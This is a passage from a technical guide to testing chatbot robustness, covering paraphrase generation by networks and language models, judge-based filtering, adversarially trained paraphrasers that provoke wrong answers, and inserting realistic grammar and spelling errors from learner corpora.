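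4. It also computes p_gen, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much it relies on generating instead of copying.
5. It combines the two:

P(w) = p_gen P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) Σ_{i: x_i = w} a_i.

The sum runs over every place where w occurs in the input, and is zero for a word that does not occur there.

6. It chooses a word with a high probability and returns to step 2, until it chooses the marker that ends the sentence.

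During training, the network receives the first sentence of a pair and adjusts its internal numbers to make the second more probable. This also teaches it when to copy words from the first sentence, without any rule about names or technical terms.

Suppose the input is "how do i install winetricks" and the decoder has written "how can i install". Its vocabulary lacks "winetricks", but that word has an attention weight of 0.8. The most probable word in the vocabulary is "it", with a probability of 0.4. If p_gen is 0.3, "winetricks" gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and "it" gets 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the network copies the name. If p_gen is 0.8, "winetricks" gets only 0.16 and "it" gets 0.32. The paraphrase becomes "how can i install it", which is grammatical but no longer says what the user wants to install. A tester can catch many such losses by checking that every name, number and technical term in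 the seed also appears in the variant.

### Choosing the structure of the paraphrase

Wieting and Gimpel also describe a network, developed with Iyyer and Zettlemoyer, that lets the user control how a sentence is restructured, which a pointer-generator network does not. Its input is a sentence and a template, which gives the top two levels of the paraphrase's grammatical structure. Given a template consisting of a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase, the network turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief".

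A tester could use this to put every seed into the same set of structures and see which structures give the chatbot trouble. However, Wieting and Gimpel's own four examples do not support their claim that the network preserves meaning while changing syntax. In the burglar sentence, "you seem to be" became the prediction "you'll be". A second template turned the sentence into a quotation and added "you said" at the end. Another input states that the Borg, the villains of *Star Trek*, will be ready for everything with Captain Picard's help. In one version, Picard prepares them himself and the sentence ends in "will it?". The other version leaves him out.

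Four examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest a weakness in the method. A template may have no room for part of the original sentence, or it may have a slot that the network can fill only by inventing something.

### Ten random paraphrases

Niu and Bansal published ten randomly chosen paraphrases from their pointer-generator network. These are more informative for a tester than hand-picked ones would be. The table groups them by main fault, with the longer ones shortened.

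| Main fault | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Lost content | download latest compat-wireless and compile | download latest and compile |
| Lost content | the installers partion manager tool | the installers manager tool |
| Lost content | are you using ubuntu on the pc right now | do you use ubuntu on the pc |
| Changed event | see if it crashes again | see if it comes again |
| Changed action | can i load an external hdd with ubuntu | can i have a external hdd with ubuntu |
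| Changed speaker and referent | just wondering how it runs | he was just wondering how he works |
| Changed speech act | thanks, any idea on options to fix? | you do n't know about options to fix ? |
| Repetition | had sound effects turned off in sound settings | the sound changed in the sound of the sound of the sound settings |
| Slightly stronger advice | you may need to create a new volume | you should create a new volume |
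| Clumsy ending | sorry i have no idea what that is | i do n't have any idea what that 's |

Only the last two and the question about using Ubuntu should clearly get the same reply as the original. A generous judge might accept a few others.

Lost content is the most common fault and is easy to overlook, because the shorter sentence often reads well. "Download latest and compile" is easy to read but no longer specifies what to download. A hotel's tester would have the same problem if the model rewrote "Can I cancel my booking without a fee?" as "Can I cancel my booking?" If the hotel lets guests cancel on the day of arrival for a fee, the answer that day is no to the first question but yes to the second.

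The changes of speaker and speech act probably both come from words missing in the input. "Just wondering how it runs" has no subject, and "any idea on options to fix?" has neither a subject nor a main verb. The network seems to have filled these gaps with what was most common in subtitles, which contain many sentences about "he" and "you". People often leave out subjects when they type to a chatbot, so a tester should check short messages like these first.

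Repetition happens when the decoder's attention keeps returning to the same input word. Niu and Bansal do not mention whether they used the mechanism that See, Liu and Manning had added to discourage this. The fault does little harm to a test because it is easy to spot, and a program that looks for repeated phrases will find most cases.

Niu and Bansal also sampled 100 messages from the Ubuntu conversations and had workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk rate each paraphrase on a five-point scale. For comparison, workers rated 100 random pairs from ParaNMT-5M in the same way. Every worker lived in the United States and had completed at least 10,000 tasks, with an approval rate above 98%. The network's paraphrases averaged 3.26 and the ParaNMT pairs 3.54.

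Niu and Bansal treat the second figure as a ceiling, since a network is unlikely to do better than the examples it learned from. By that standard the network did well, though the ceiling is low. The gap of 0.28 between the two figures may be due to chance. Only one person rated each pair, and if the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is plausible on this scale, two samples of 100 could easily differ by that much.

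An average also does not show how many paraphrases a tester could use, because a mean of 3.26 might come from 100 middling paraphrases or from a mixture of excellent and useless ones. The raters were probably lenient on technical points. Niu and Bansal acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that such workers are seldom experts on Ubuntu, and somebody who has never heard of compat-wireless may not mind its absence.

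As further evidence that the paraphrases are faithful, Niu and Bansal cite the similarity between the embeddings of the original and paraphrased messages, which averaged 0.70 for one of their dialogue systems and 0.76 for the other. This is weak support, because messages in which they had swapped a word for its opposite scored 0.98 on the same measure.

### When the paraphraser tidies the input

Some paraphrasers improve the sentence. Wieting and Gimpel trained a simpler network on ParaNMT-50M, without the copying mechanism, and found that it corrected grammar and standardized its input. It rewrote a product review with a missing verb, "overall, i that it's a decent buy, and am happy that i own it", as "it's a good buy, and i'm happy to own it". Nobody had trained it to correct mistakes. It probably does so because translation software writes mostly standard English, and the network learned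 to imitate that software's output.

Wieting and Gimpel saw this tidying as a possible way to correct grammar or clean up text before another program reads it. But it can distort a rewording test, because a paraphrase that removes a slip from a guest's question is easier to understand than the seed. Suppose the new wording makes 6 replies in 100 wrong, while the tidying corrects 6 others. The chatbot's overall score stays the same, so it appears unaffected by wording even though 12 replies have changed.

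Niu and Bansal's network corrected errors less consistently. It removed a stray full stop from "a bit . annoying", but it also introduced errors, producing "a external hdd" and "didn't realized". A tester using these rewrites to see how a chatbot handles new wording would also be measuring the effects of the corrections and the new errors.

Large language models write much cleaner English, so they may well tidy the text more. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in several widely used tests of language models. They requested three kinds of paraphrase: one that changes the words, one that changes the sentence structure and one with no rules. For most of the models tested, these paraphrases lowered scores much less than typing errors did, and some models scored slightly higher on them than on the original questions.

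Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations for the small effect of paraphrasing. The models may be robust to it, or GPT-4o may have made the questions easier, either by standardizing the language or by writing in a style that language models handle best. Their experiments do not settle which is right. Having people reword a sample of the same questions would be a more direct test. If both sets of paraphrases were valid and the models did worse on the human ones, GPT-4o's style would partly explain the small effect.

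For a smaller project, it may be enough to run a grammar checker over the seeds and the variants and compare the error counts. The tester can also tell the paraphraser to keep the guest's tone, spelling and punctuation, though it may still change some of these. If the test will include grammar mistakes as well as paraphrases, the tester should paraphrase first and insert the mistakes afterwards, because the paraphraser may remove mistakes that are already there.

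### Asking a large language model for paraphrases

A tester today would rarely train a network for this job, because it is simpler to give a large language model the seed and an instruction. The most important part of the instruction lists what must stay the same. For the hotel, the instruction might read: "Reword this guest's question. Keep the request, all names, dates and amounts, and every condition. Do not answer the question or add anything to it. Write as a guest would in a chat window." Without the ban on answering, a model may reply to the guest instead of rewording the question.

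The tester can also ask for one kind of change at a time. Changing only the words turns "Can I cancel my booking without a fee?" into "Can I call off my reservation free of charge?" Changing the structure gives "Is there a fee for cancelling my booking?" A free rewording might be "If I have to cancel, will it cost me anything?" If the chatbot fails on only one of these, the tester knows which kind of change to investigate.

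Linguists have much finer lists of such changes, including a type called *identity* for pairs in which nothing changes. *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged ChatGPT-3.5's attempts to apply one named type of change to a sentence while keeping its meaning. The experiment used ten sentences for each type. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, argues that splitting paraphrases into types shows which changes preserve the meaning, and finds that even advanced models struggle with it. Newer models should follow such requests better than ChatGPT-3.5, but a tester who needs one particular change should still confirm that the model has made that change and no other.

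Models differ in how freely they paraphrase. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same paraphrasing instruction and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, judge whether each paraphrase kept the original question's meaning. They also scored how much the paraphrases of each question differed from one another, with higher scores for more variety.

| Paraphraser | Meaning kept | Average variety |
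|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.4% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.0% | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7% | 0.90 |

Qwen3-8B has the best result in the first column, partly because it stayed close to the original wording. Passing a test made of near-copies is weak evidence that a chatbot can handle rephrased questions. Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model, produced varied paraphrases but changed the meaning of more than a third of the questions. DeepSeek-V3 scored its own paraphrases in this comparison, which may have raised its results slightly.

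Since even good paraphrasers make mistakes, testers commonly use other models to filter out bad paraphrases before they reach the chatbot. Separate models are preferable because a paraphraser that gets a question's meaning wrong when rewriting it may make the same mistake when checking the result.

### A paraphrase check from start to finish

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of such a check. Its benchmark, ProtectionBench, has 285 short scenes in which a person or animal is in little danger while an object is about to be damaged. In one scene, rain starts to fall on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour, and the model must choose which to bring under cover first. Many models often chose the dog, and Li and colleagues wanted to know whether this depended on the wording of the scenes.

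They had Gemini 3.8 Flash write one paraphrase of each prompt. They told it to keep the person or animal, the object, the setting, the physical conditions, the numbers and the waiting time. It also had to keep the two options in their original order, since changing the order might itself affect the choice. They told it not to answer the question or add dangers, conclusions about risk, moral rules or a third option.

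Two judges, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then compared each paraphrase with its original without seeing each other's verdict. They answered four separate questions:

- Does the paraphrase mean the same?
- Does it keep all the constraints of the task?
- Is it natural English?
- Has the wording changed substantially?

The last question guards against near-copies. Li and colleagues discarded a paraphrase if either judge answered no to any of the four questions, and they did not repair the rejects. This left 262 of the 285 (92%). They also read 50 paraphrases themselves and found no change of meaning. If those 50 were a random sample, the result is still compatible with up to about 6% of all the paraphrases having changed meaning.

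In the published example, the paraphrase starts with the rain instead of the dog. "Lead the dog under an awning" becomes "guide the dog beneath an awning", and "and why?" becomes "and what is your reasoning?" The meaning is the same, but the tone is more formal, which fits the suspicion that language models tidy text they rewrite.

Four models answered each accepted paraphrase four times, and Li and colleagues compared these answers with those they already had for the originals. The table shows how often the models chose the person or animal first. The 95% interval is the range of changes that fits the data reasonably well.

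| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

All four intervals include zero, so Li and colleagues found no reliable shift. The intervals are wide because the prompts are not independent. They come from only 34 basic scenes, many of which appear several times with a different animal or person, so Li and colleagues treated each scene and its variations as one unit. For Jev, the data fit a fall of 22 points almost as well as no change. Li and colleagues claim only that the result holds for the paraphrases they tested.

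The comparison has two weaknesses that a tester could avoid. One is that GPT-5.6 Terra classified most of the answers to the paraphrases, while a panel of other models had classified most of the original answers, so a small shift might come from the change of classifier.

The more important weakness is that the check compares overall rates. GLM 5.3 Flash chose the person or animal at least once in four attempts on 105 of the 262 original prompts (40.08%) and on the same number of paraphrases, but these were not necessarily paraphrases of the same 105 prompts. The rate would stay the same if as many choices changed in one direction as in the other. Comparing overall rates was enough for Li and colleagues, who wanted to know whether their headline figures depended on the wording, but a rewording test has to compare each seed with its own variant.

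### Training a paraphraser to cause errors

Li and colleagues used whatever ordinary paraphrases the model wrote, while Yu and colleagues trained a paraphraser to find wordings that make another model give a wrong answer. Yu's team started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. For each question, the paraphraser writes a group of candidates and is trained to favour those that score better than the rest.

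The training has two stages. In the first, a candidate paraphrase earns one point if DeepSeek-V3 judges that it means the same as the original question, and up to one more for differing from the other accepted candidates. Rejected candidates earn nothing. Without this stage, the paraphraser would produce too many invalid questions to learn much from the second stage.

The second stage uses about 7,000 factual questions that a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B had answered correctly. That copy now answers the paraphrase y, and DeepSeek-V3 compares its answer with the reference answer. The error score H(y) is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for one that is only roughly right and 2 for a wrong one. With D(y) for the variety score, the reward is

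R(y) = 1 + D(y) + H(y) if y keeps the meaning and H(y) > 0, and R(y) = 0 otherwise.

A clear, natural paraphrase that gets a correct answer therefore earns no reward. The answering model always chose its most probable words, so its answer to the same question should not have varied between runs. If it answered the original question correctly and the paraphrase incorrectly, the error could be attributed to the new wording.

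Yu and colleagues tested the result on questions that the answering model got right in their original form. They counted an error only if the judge accepted the paraphrase. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B on 323 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions.

| Paraphraser | Meaning kept | Error after one paraphrase | Error after at least one of five |
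|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 64.7% | 30.3% | 72.1% |
| The same after stage one | 80.4% | 38.7% | 75.9% |
| The same after both stages | 87.5% | 45.5% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, untrained | 97.7% | 50.8% | 84.5% |

The training clearly worked, but DeepSeek-V3, without this training, caused more errors than the trained model with a single paraphrase and was only about one point behind with five. All the models had the same instruction, which asked for "confusing stylistic patterns" and suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. A tester with access to a strong model can therefore get much the same effect with a prompt alone.

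Part of the trained paraphraser's improvement comes from preserving the meaning of more questions. Dividing the error rate after one paraphrase by the share of paraphrases that kept the meaning gives a rough error rate per accepted paraphrase. This rate is 47% for the untrained model, 48% after stage one, and 52% for both the fully trained model and DeepSeek-V3. When Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions instead, the rate rose more, from 53% to 63%, so the trained model also seems to find harder wordings. These are estimates because the share that kept the meaning comes from all of TruthfulQA, not just the questions each model got right.

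The paraphraser also caused errors in models that were not used in its training. The strongest of them, GPT-5, answered incorrectly after 6.2% of single paraphrases on TruthfulQA. When tested on five wordings of each question, it got 14.6% of the questions wrong at least once. Paraphrases that caused errors were very similar in length and depth of grammatical structure to those that did not.

Yu and colleagues then used the paraphrases to train the model Qwen3-8B and tested it on eight new paraphrases of each question. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the paraphrases, the share of questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly in every accepted wording rose from 5.7% to 18.3%, but the share it answered correctly in at least one fell from 42.0% to 36.0%. The model had become more consistent, partly because it now gave wrong answers to every wording of some questions that it had sometimes answered correctly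 before.

### Typical wordings and harmful wordings

The results of the two studies are not comparable, because ordinary paraphrases and deliberately difficult ones measure different things. For a given seed, let q(y) be the share of customers who would word the question as y, and let e(y) be 1 if the chatbot's reply to y is wrong and 0 if it is right. A tester who samples typical wordings estimates

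Σ_y q(y) e(y),

which is the share of customers who get a wrong reply. A tester who searches for harmful wordings wants to know whether there is any valid y with e(y) = 1, even if q(y) is practically zero.

"Is the cancellation of a booking of mine something for which no fee is levied?" is a valid variant of the hotel's question, but guests are unlikely to type it. If the chatbot gets it wrong, the hotel has found a weakness that may never affect anyone. Searching for such variants is worthwhile when a single wrong reply could do serious harm, as with questions about allergies, or when some users will look for weaknesses themselves. It also finds difficult examples for training. To estimate how often guests get the wrong information, the hotel needs typical wordings.

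A search also finds more errors the more paraphrases it tries. If each paraphrase caused an error with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of k paraphrases would do so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For GPT-5's rate of 6.2% and five paraphrases, that gives 27%. The observed rate was lower, at 14.6%, probably because the errors were concentrated in certain questions, but still more than twice the rate for a single paraphrase. A report that compares a figure for the worst of five wordings with a figure for one wording should always say which is which.

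Invalid variants do more damage in a search, because changing the question is a very easy way to get a "wrong" answer. Yu and colleagues checked for this. DeepSeek-V3, the judge used in training, accepted 87% of the trained paraphraser's questions, and two other judges accepted 84% and 86%. Graduate students also checked the paraphrases of 100 questions and judged that 83% of single paraphrases kept the meaning. The paraphraser had therefore not merely learned to write invalid questions that its training judge would accept.

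Even a few mistakes by the judge can matter when the chatbot is good. Suppose 5% of the accepted paraphrases are invalid, and all of these are recorded as chatbot errors. If the chatbot fails on 45% of the valid ones, about a tenth of the recorded errors are false alarms. If it fails on only 3%, nearly two thirds of them are false alarms. People should read the failures that a search finds, especially with a strong chatbot.

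Sampling typical wordings is difficult because nobody knows q(y) exactly. A language model's ordinary paraphrases are not a random sample of what customers write, and are probably longer, tidier and more polite. The best source is the chatbot's own message log, where a tester can collect different wordings of the same request. If there is no log, the next best option is to ask a few dozen people how they would word the question. The tester can then compare the language model's paraphrases with either collection for length, formality and number of mistakes.

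## Inserting grammar errors taken from corrected writing

Paraphrasing software tends to tidy a guest's question, so a tester has to insert grammar mistakes separately to see how a chatbot handles them. Guests may never make the mistakes that a tester invents, but the tester can take real ones from a grammar-correction corpus. If a teacher changed "without fee" to "without a fee" in a student's letter, the tester can make the opposite change in a seed. To do this for thousands of seeds, the tester builds an *error look-up table*, which maps correct words and phrases to the wrong forms people wrote.

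### Running corrections backwards

1. Align each original sentence with its corrected version, so that the unchanged words line up and the changed stretches stand out.
2. Extract each changed stretch as a pair, consisting of the wrong form and the right form. Note the context too, such as the parts of speech of the words on either side.
3. Reverse the pairs and count them. The table now gives the wrong forms for each right form in each context, and how often people used them.
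4. Look up every word and short phrase of the seed, and keep the positions where both the form and the context match.
5. Choose a position and a wrong form at random, with a higher chance for likelier errors.
6. Repeat until the variant has the intended number of errors, and record every change.

Step 5 needs an error rate. Let r be the right form, w the wrong form and c the context. If n(r→w, c) is how often an editor changed w to r in that context, and N(r, c) is how often r occurs there in the corrected text, then

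rate(r→w | c) = n(r→w, c) / N(r, c).

N includes the many cases where the writer got r right. Without N, frequent words would seem error-prone merely because they are frequent.

Suppose "a" stands between a preposition and a noun 2,000 times in the corrected text, and writers had left it out 100 times (5%) and written "the" 20 times (1%). Suppose also that a plain verb follows "can I" 400 times, and writers had used the "-ing" form 4 times (1%). If each variant of "Can I cancel my booking without a fee?" gets one of these errors, chosen in proportion to their rates, five variants in seven will end in "without fee", one in seven will end in "without the fee", and one in seven will start with "Can I cancelling".

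Using the context keeps the tester from inserting errors that nobody makes. Some people write "on the morning" for "in the morning", but a table that replaced "in" with "on" everywhere would also produce "Can I pay on cash?" Each narrow context appears rarely, though, so the tester needs a broader one to fall back on when the counts are too small.

### Edited physics articles as a source

Niu and Bansal built their table from AESW, a corpus named after a competition in the automated evaluation of scientific writing. Daudaravicius, Banchs and colleagues (2016) compiled it from 9,919 journal articles published between 2006 and 2013, as they describe in *A Report on the Automatic Evaluation of Scientific Writing Shared Task*. Professional editors, all native speakers of English, had corrected the articles for publication. In the training set, 53% of the paragraphs come from mathematics and physics,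 and 21% from engineering.

In their survey *Grammatical Error Correction*, Bryant, Yuan and colleagues (2023) put AESW at about 35.5 million words and note that many of its sentences have placeholders instead of the original formulas or citations. Niu and Bansal's released code does not include the corpus, so anyone rebuilding their table has to obtain it separately, under a licence that prohibits commercial use.

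Tags in the corpus show which words the editor deleted and inserted, but not which insertion replaced which deletion, because that is not always obvious. Pairing each deletion with the insertion next to it can go badly wrong. For example, one sentence in the training data describes a memory cell that stores information "in the form of charge in the body region", followed by "at the back channel surface near to the source". The editor swapped the two phrases and hyphenated "back channel". The alignment software matched the four occurrences of "the" and marked everything else in the two phrases as changed. This method would then produce twelve pairs, all of them false. The resulting table would list "form" as a mistake for "back-channel" and "charge" as a mistake for "near".

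A minimum count of about five will remove nonsense pairs like this, because they hardly ever occur twice. But the same sentence also pairs "in" with "at" and "in" with "to", which look just like real preposition errors. Comparing all the deleted words in a sentence with all the inserted ones is safer. Here the two lists are almost identical, which means the editor moved text instead of correcting it, so the tester can skip the sentence.

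Niu and Bansal used two rules in addition to the table. One replaces an inflected verb with its infinitive ("installed" becomes "install"), and the other replaces a plural noun with its singular. Native speakers and learners both make these mistakes. As with their paraphrases, Niu and Bansal accepted a wrong form only if it was in the dialogue system's vocabulary. They don't mention any condition on the context or any limit on the number of errors in a message.

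### What the table did to two messages

They give two examples. In one, an Ubuntu user recommends ThinkPad laptops because "they are pretty support and have decent hardware". This becomes "they are quite support and have descent hardwares", and the "i" at the start of the message becomes "ii". In the other, "but i know name of package, how to install it then" becomes "but ii know names of packaging , how to installs it then".

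Only two of these eight replacements are the kind of grammar error the test was meant to contain. "Hardwares" pluralizes a noun that has no plural, a common mistake among learners, and "to installs" has the wrong verb form. "Descent" for "decent" is a realistic spelling error, and hard for a spell checker to find because "descent" is also a word, but it belongs in a separate set of variants.

Swapping "pretty" for "quite" introduces no error, because the mistake in both "they are quite support" and "they are pretty support" is the word "support". The pair probably came from a stylistic edit or a faulty alignment.

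"ii" is an artefact. Scientific articles often number their conditions (i), (ii) and (iii), and an editor who renumbered a list would create such a pair. The table had no condition on context, so it also applied the pair to the pronoun "i", one of the most common words in a chat, and may have affected many messages. The vocabulary rule did not help because "ii" was in the vocabulary. It may be there because Ubuntu prints "ii" beside each installed package and users paste those lists into their messages.

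"Packaging" changes the meaning. For a Linux user, packaging is the work of turning a program into a package, and knowing the name of that work doesn't help anyone install a package. Changing "name" to "names" removes an error instead of adding one, because "I know name of package" needs an article before "name", whereas "I know names of" is possible English.

The two extra rules did not cause any of this, because they only remove endings, and all three changes of ending in the examples add an "s".

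The unaltered seeds also contained mistakes, so Niu and Bansal compared messages with some errors to messages with more, or occasionally fewer. Both of their dialogue systems scored lower on the altered messages, but that does not measure the effect of adding a grammar mistake to an otherwise correct message. To measure that effect, a tester should have a person correct the seeds first. The uncorrected seeds are still worth sending to the chatbot because they contain real users' mistakes.

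### Real edits that make poor tests

Even a correctly paired edit may be useless. Daudaravicius and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes in AESW are "matters of opinion" that depend on an editor's training and habits. Reversing one of these gives another correct sentence, and counting it as an error makes the chatbot look better than it is. Suppose the chatbot fails on 10% of questions that contain a real error and on 2% of questions that do not. If a third of the questions meant to contain an error are correct, the measured failure rate will be about 7%.

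The people who wrote the corrected texts may differ from the chatbot's users. An engineer's errors in a sentence about memory cells are a poor guide to what a hotel guest will type. Articles and essays also consist mostly of statements, so they contain few of the errors people make only when asking questions, such as "How much costs the room?"

Some sentences are wrong only in certain contexts. Bryant and colleagues' survey gives the example "I like the ice cream", which is wrong if the writer means ice cream in general but right if the writer is comparing two desserts. A table built from single sentences can't distinguish the two cases.

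The most serious problem is that an inserted error can produce a correct sentence with a different meaning. Suppose the hotel lets one child per room stay for free. A rule that turns plurals into singulars changes "Can my children stay for free?" into "Can my child stay for free?" and treats the second as a faulty version of the first, although the two need different replies. A change of tense turns "Did you charge my card?", which is about a particular payment, into "Do you charge my card?", which is about the hotel's policy. If an editor once inserted a missing "not", the reversed entry can turn "I have not paid" into "I have paid". Preposition errors can also change the meaning, as when "before noon" becomes "after noon".

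A reader of "Can my child stay for free?" has no reason to suspect that the guest has two children, but "Can I cancelling my booking?" is safe because it is obviously wrong. It helps to run a grammar checker over the variants and set aside those in which it finds no errors, since these are either style edits or new questions and don't belong in a test of grammar mistakes.

### Learner corpora and types of error

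Corpora of learners' writing are a better source than AESW for most chatbots. The best known is NUCLE, which Ng, Wu and colleagues (2013) describe in *The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* as a collection of essays by non-native English speakers studying at the National University of Singapore, corrected by the university's English instructors. The version they used has 1,397 essays. Its errors include "People still prefers to bear the risk", which is much closer to what a guest might write than a sentence about back channels.

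*The BEA-2019 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and colleagues, 2019) introduced W&I+LOCNESS. The W&I part has 3,600 letters, stories, articles and essays that learners around the world sent to a website for feedback, each labeled with the writer's level. The LOCNESS part adds 100 essays by British and American students. Lang-8 comes from a website where learners correct each other. It is by far the largest of these corpora, with over a million sentences, but it is less reliable because the correctors are not professionals and often rewrite whole passages. FCE has 1,244 scripts from an exam for intermediate learners.

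Each corpus had its own system of error types, or none, so Bryant and colleagues relabelled them all with ERRANT, which allowed direct comparison for the first time. ERRANT aligns the original and corrected versions of a sentence and uses rules to sort the edits into 25 main types. The table shows the share of edits for some of these types. The first row is the total number of edits divided by the number of words in the corpus, counting punctuation marks as words.

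| | NUCLE | W&I (training part) | Lang-8 | FCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits per 100 words | 3.8 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| Articles and other determiners | 16.0% | 11.3% | 11.9% | 10.9% |
| Prepositions | 7.7% | 9.8% | 8.0% | 11.2% |
| Noun number | 8.1% | 4.1% | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| Verb tense | 7.0% | 6.1% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Spelling | 0.3% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Punctuation | 5.2% | 17.2% | 6.1% | 9.7% |
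| Other | 25.7% | 12.8% | 26.6% | 13.3% |

The labels let a tester leave out error types that cause trouble, such as verb tense, and study the rest one at a time. It also makes sense to drop the "other" type. Bryant and colleagues suspect it is so large in NUCLE and Lang-8 because the edits there are longer and messier. Only about 60% of the edits replace one word or phrase with another. Most of the rest add a missing word or remove an unnecessary one, so a table that only swaps words misses a large share of real errors. To reproduce them, the tester has to delete words from the seed and insert unnecessary ones.

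The first row shows how far the 2018 examples are from ordinary writing. Niu and Bansal changed 8 of the 25 words in their table's two messages, or 32%, about three times the rate at which editors changed words in W&I. At W&I's rate, an eight-word question would have slightly less than one error on average.

Error rates also depend on who does the correcting. For their competition, Ng and colleagues had 25 students at the same university write 50 new essays, and a lecturer there corrected them. The lecturer made almost 12 corrections per 100 words, three times the rate in NUCLE. The new essays covered only two topics, but a stricter corrector probably explains most of the difference, since it seems unlikely that the students' English was that much worse. No corpus therefore gives the true rate at which people make mistakes.

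To check whether inserted errors have a realistic mix of types, a tester can label them with ERRANT and compare the result with a corpus. If p_t is the share of type t among the inserted errors and q_t is its share in the corpus, the distance between the two is

D = ½ Σ_t |p_t − q_t|,

which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no type in common. Using the full list of types, D is 0.12 between FCE and W&I, and 0.26 between NUCLE and W&I. It would therefore be unreasonable to demand a distance near zero, since real writing differs by this much from one group of learners to another. A distance of 0.5 would be a bad sign.

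### Confusion sets

A tester can insert the most common errors using *confusion sets* instead of a long table. A confusion set is a short list of forms that people mix up, such as "a", "an", "the" and no article. In *Neural Machine Translation of Text from Non-Native Speakers*, Anastasopoulos, Lui and colleagues (2018) used confusion sets for articles, prepositions, noun number and subject-verb agreement, and took most of the probabilities from NUCLE. They used a parser, a program that analyses grammatical structure, to find where each error could occur, then inserted exactly one error per sentence where possible. The resulting errors include "based in which" for "based on which" and "226 vote" for "226 votes".

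Ng and colleagues counted that those four types make up about 32% of the errors in NUCLE, so imitating them leaves out about two thirds of the students' errors. Anastasopoulos and colleagues trained a translation system on a mixture of correct sentences, sentences with these artificial errors and sentences with a missing letter, then tested it on sentences written by real learners. The learners' mistakes lowered its score only about half as much as they lowered the score of a system trained on correct sentences alone. This is some evidence that the artificial errors resemble real ones, at least in part. The method is still in use, for example in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (2025).

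In *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, Yin, Long and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to eight types of error, including verb form, word order and word choice. They sampled the types in the proportions found in NUCLE, which made the mix of errors realistic. They changed at most 15% of the words in a sentence, which allows one change in an eight-word question. With random placement, they changed between 12.5% and 14.5% of the words, which is unrealistically high because, by their own count, only about 6% of the words in NUCLE are wrong.

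Their word-choice errors are also doubtful, because they treated ten dictionary synonyms of a word as equally likely mistakes. This turned "lots of fun" into "lots of merriment", which is odd but not wrong. One of their examples has the same fault as "names". A film review contained the faulty clause "its ambitions far exceeding the abilities", and the program corrected the clause by changing "exceeding" to "exceed".

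Yin and colleagues measured how often the errors changed the right answer. Two of them judged 200 altered examples from two tasks, and gave the same answer as for the original in about 88% of cases. Some of the other 12% may be ordinary inconsistency, since people agree on only about 92% of the unaltered examples in one of the tasks. The 200 examples also came from a search for errors that would mislead a model, which tends to favour errors that change the meaning, so errors placed at random should change the right answer less often.

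*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) inserts determiner, preposition, verb and spelling errors in the proportions found in FCE, NUCLE and W&I+LOCNESS, affecting 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words. According to the paper, the usual rate in learners' writing is 10% to 20%, so the 30% setting is deliberately extreme. Testing several rates helps when the true rate is uncertain, because a tester can see how quickly the chatbot's replies get worse as errors increase.

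One error per variant is a good start, as with paraphrases, but it should not be the only setting. Many users make both grammar and typing mistakes in the same message. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) reports that the combination lowers the scores of current language models more than either kind of mistake does alone.

### Misspellings and wrong endings

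Tables of misspellings work the same way as tables of grammar errors. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, compiled them for French, German and Czech from Wikipedia's edit histories and learners' essays. The errors are real, but the resulting texts are unlike anything people write, because Belinkov and Bisk replaced every word for which they had an error. This affected 40% of the words in the German test set, 41% in the French and 51% in the Czech. They also chose among a word's errors with equal probability, so a rare error was as likely as a common one.

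They also examined about 40 of the German errors. A third were words spelled as they sound, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third had missing letters. Their artificial errors, which scrambled letters or replaced one with its neighbour on the keyboard, included neither kind, so translation systems trained only on them did badly on the real errors. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports better results after adding deleted and inserted letters. Systems trained on that mixture recovered between 20% and 50% of the performance they had lost to real misspellings, depending on the language. Random typos can thus partly substitute for real misspellings, and deleted letters are an important part of the mixture.

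Another option is to change only the endings of words. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time!*, wrote a program that tries other forms of each noun, verb and adjective and keeps those that most damage a model's answer. For example, "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" became "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" Each word keeps its root and part of speech, which helps preserve the meaning.

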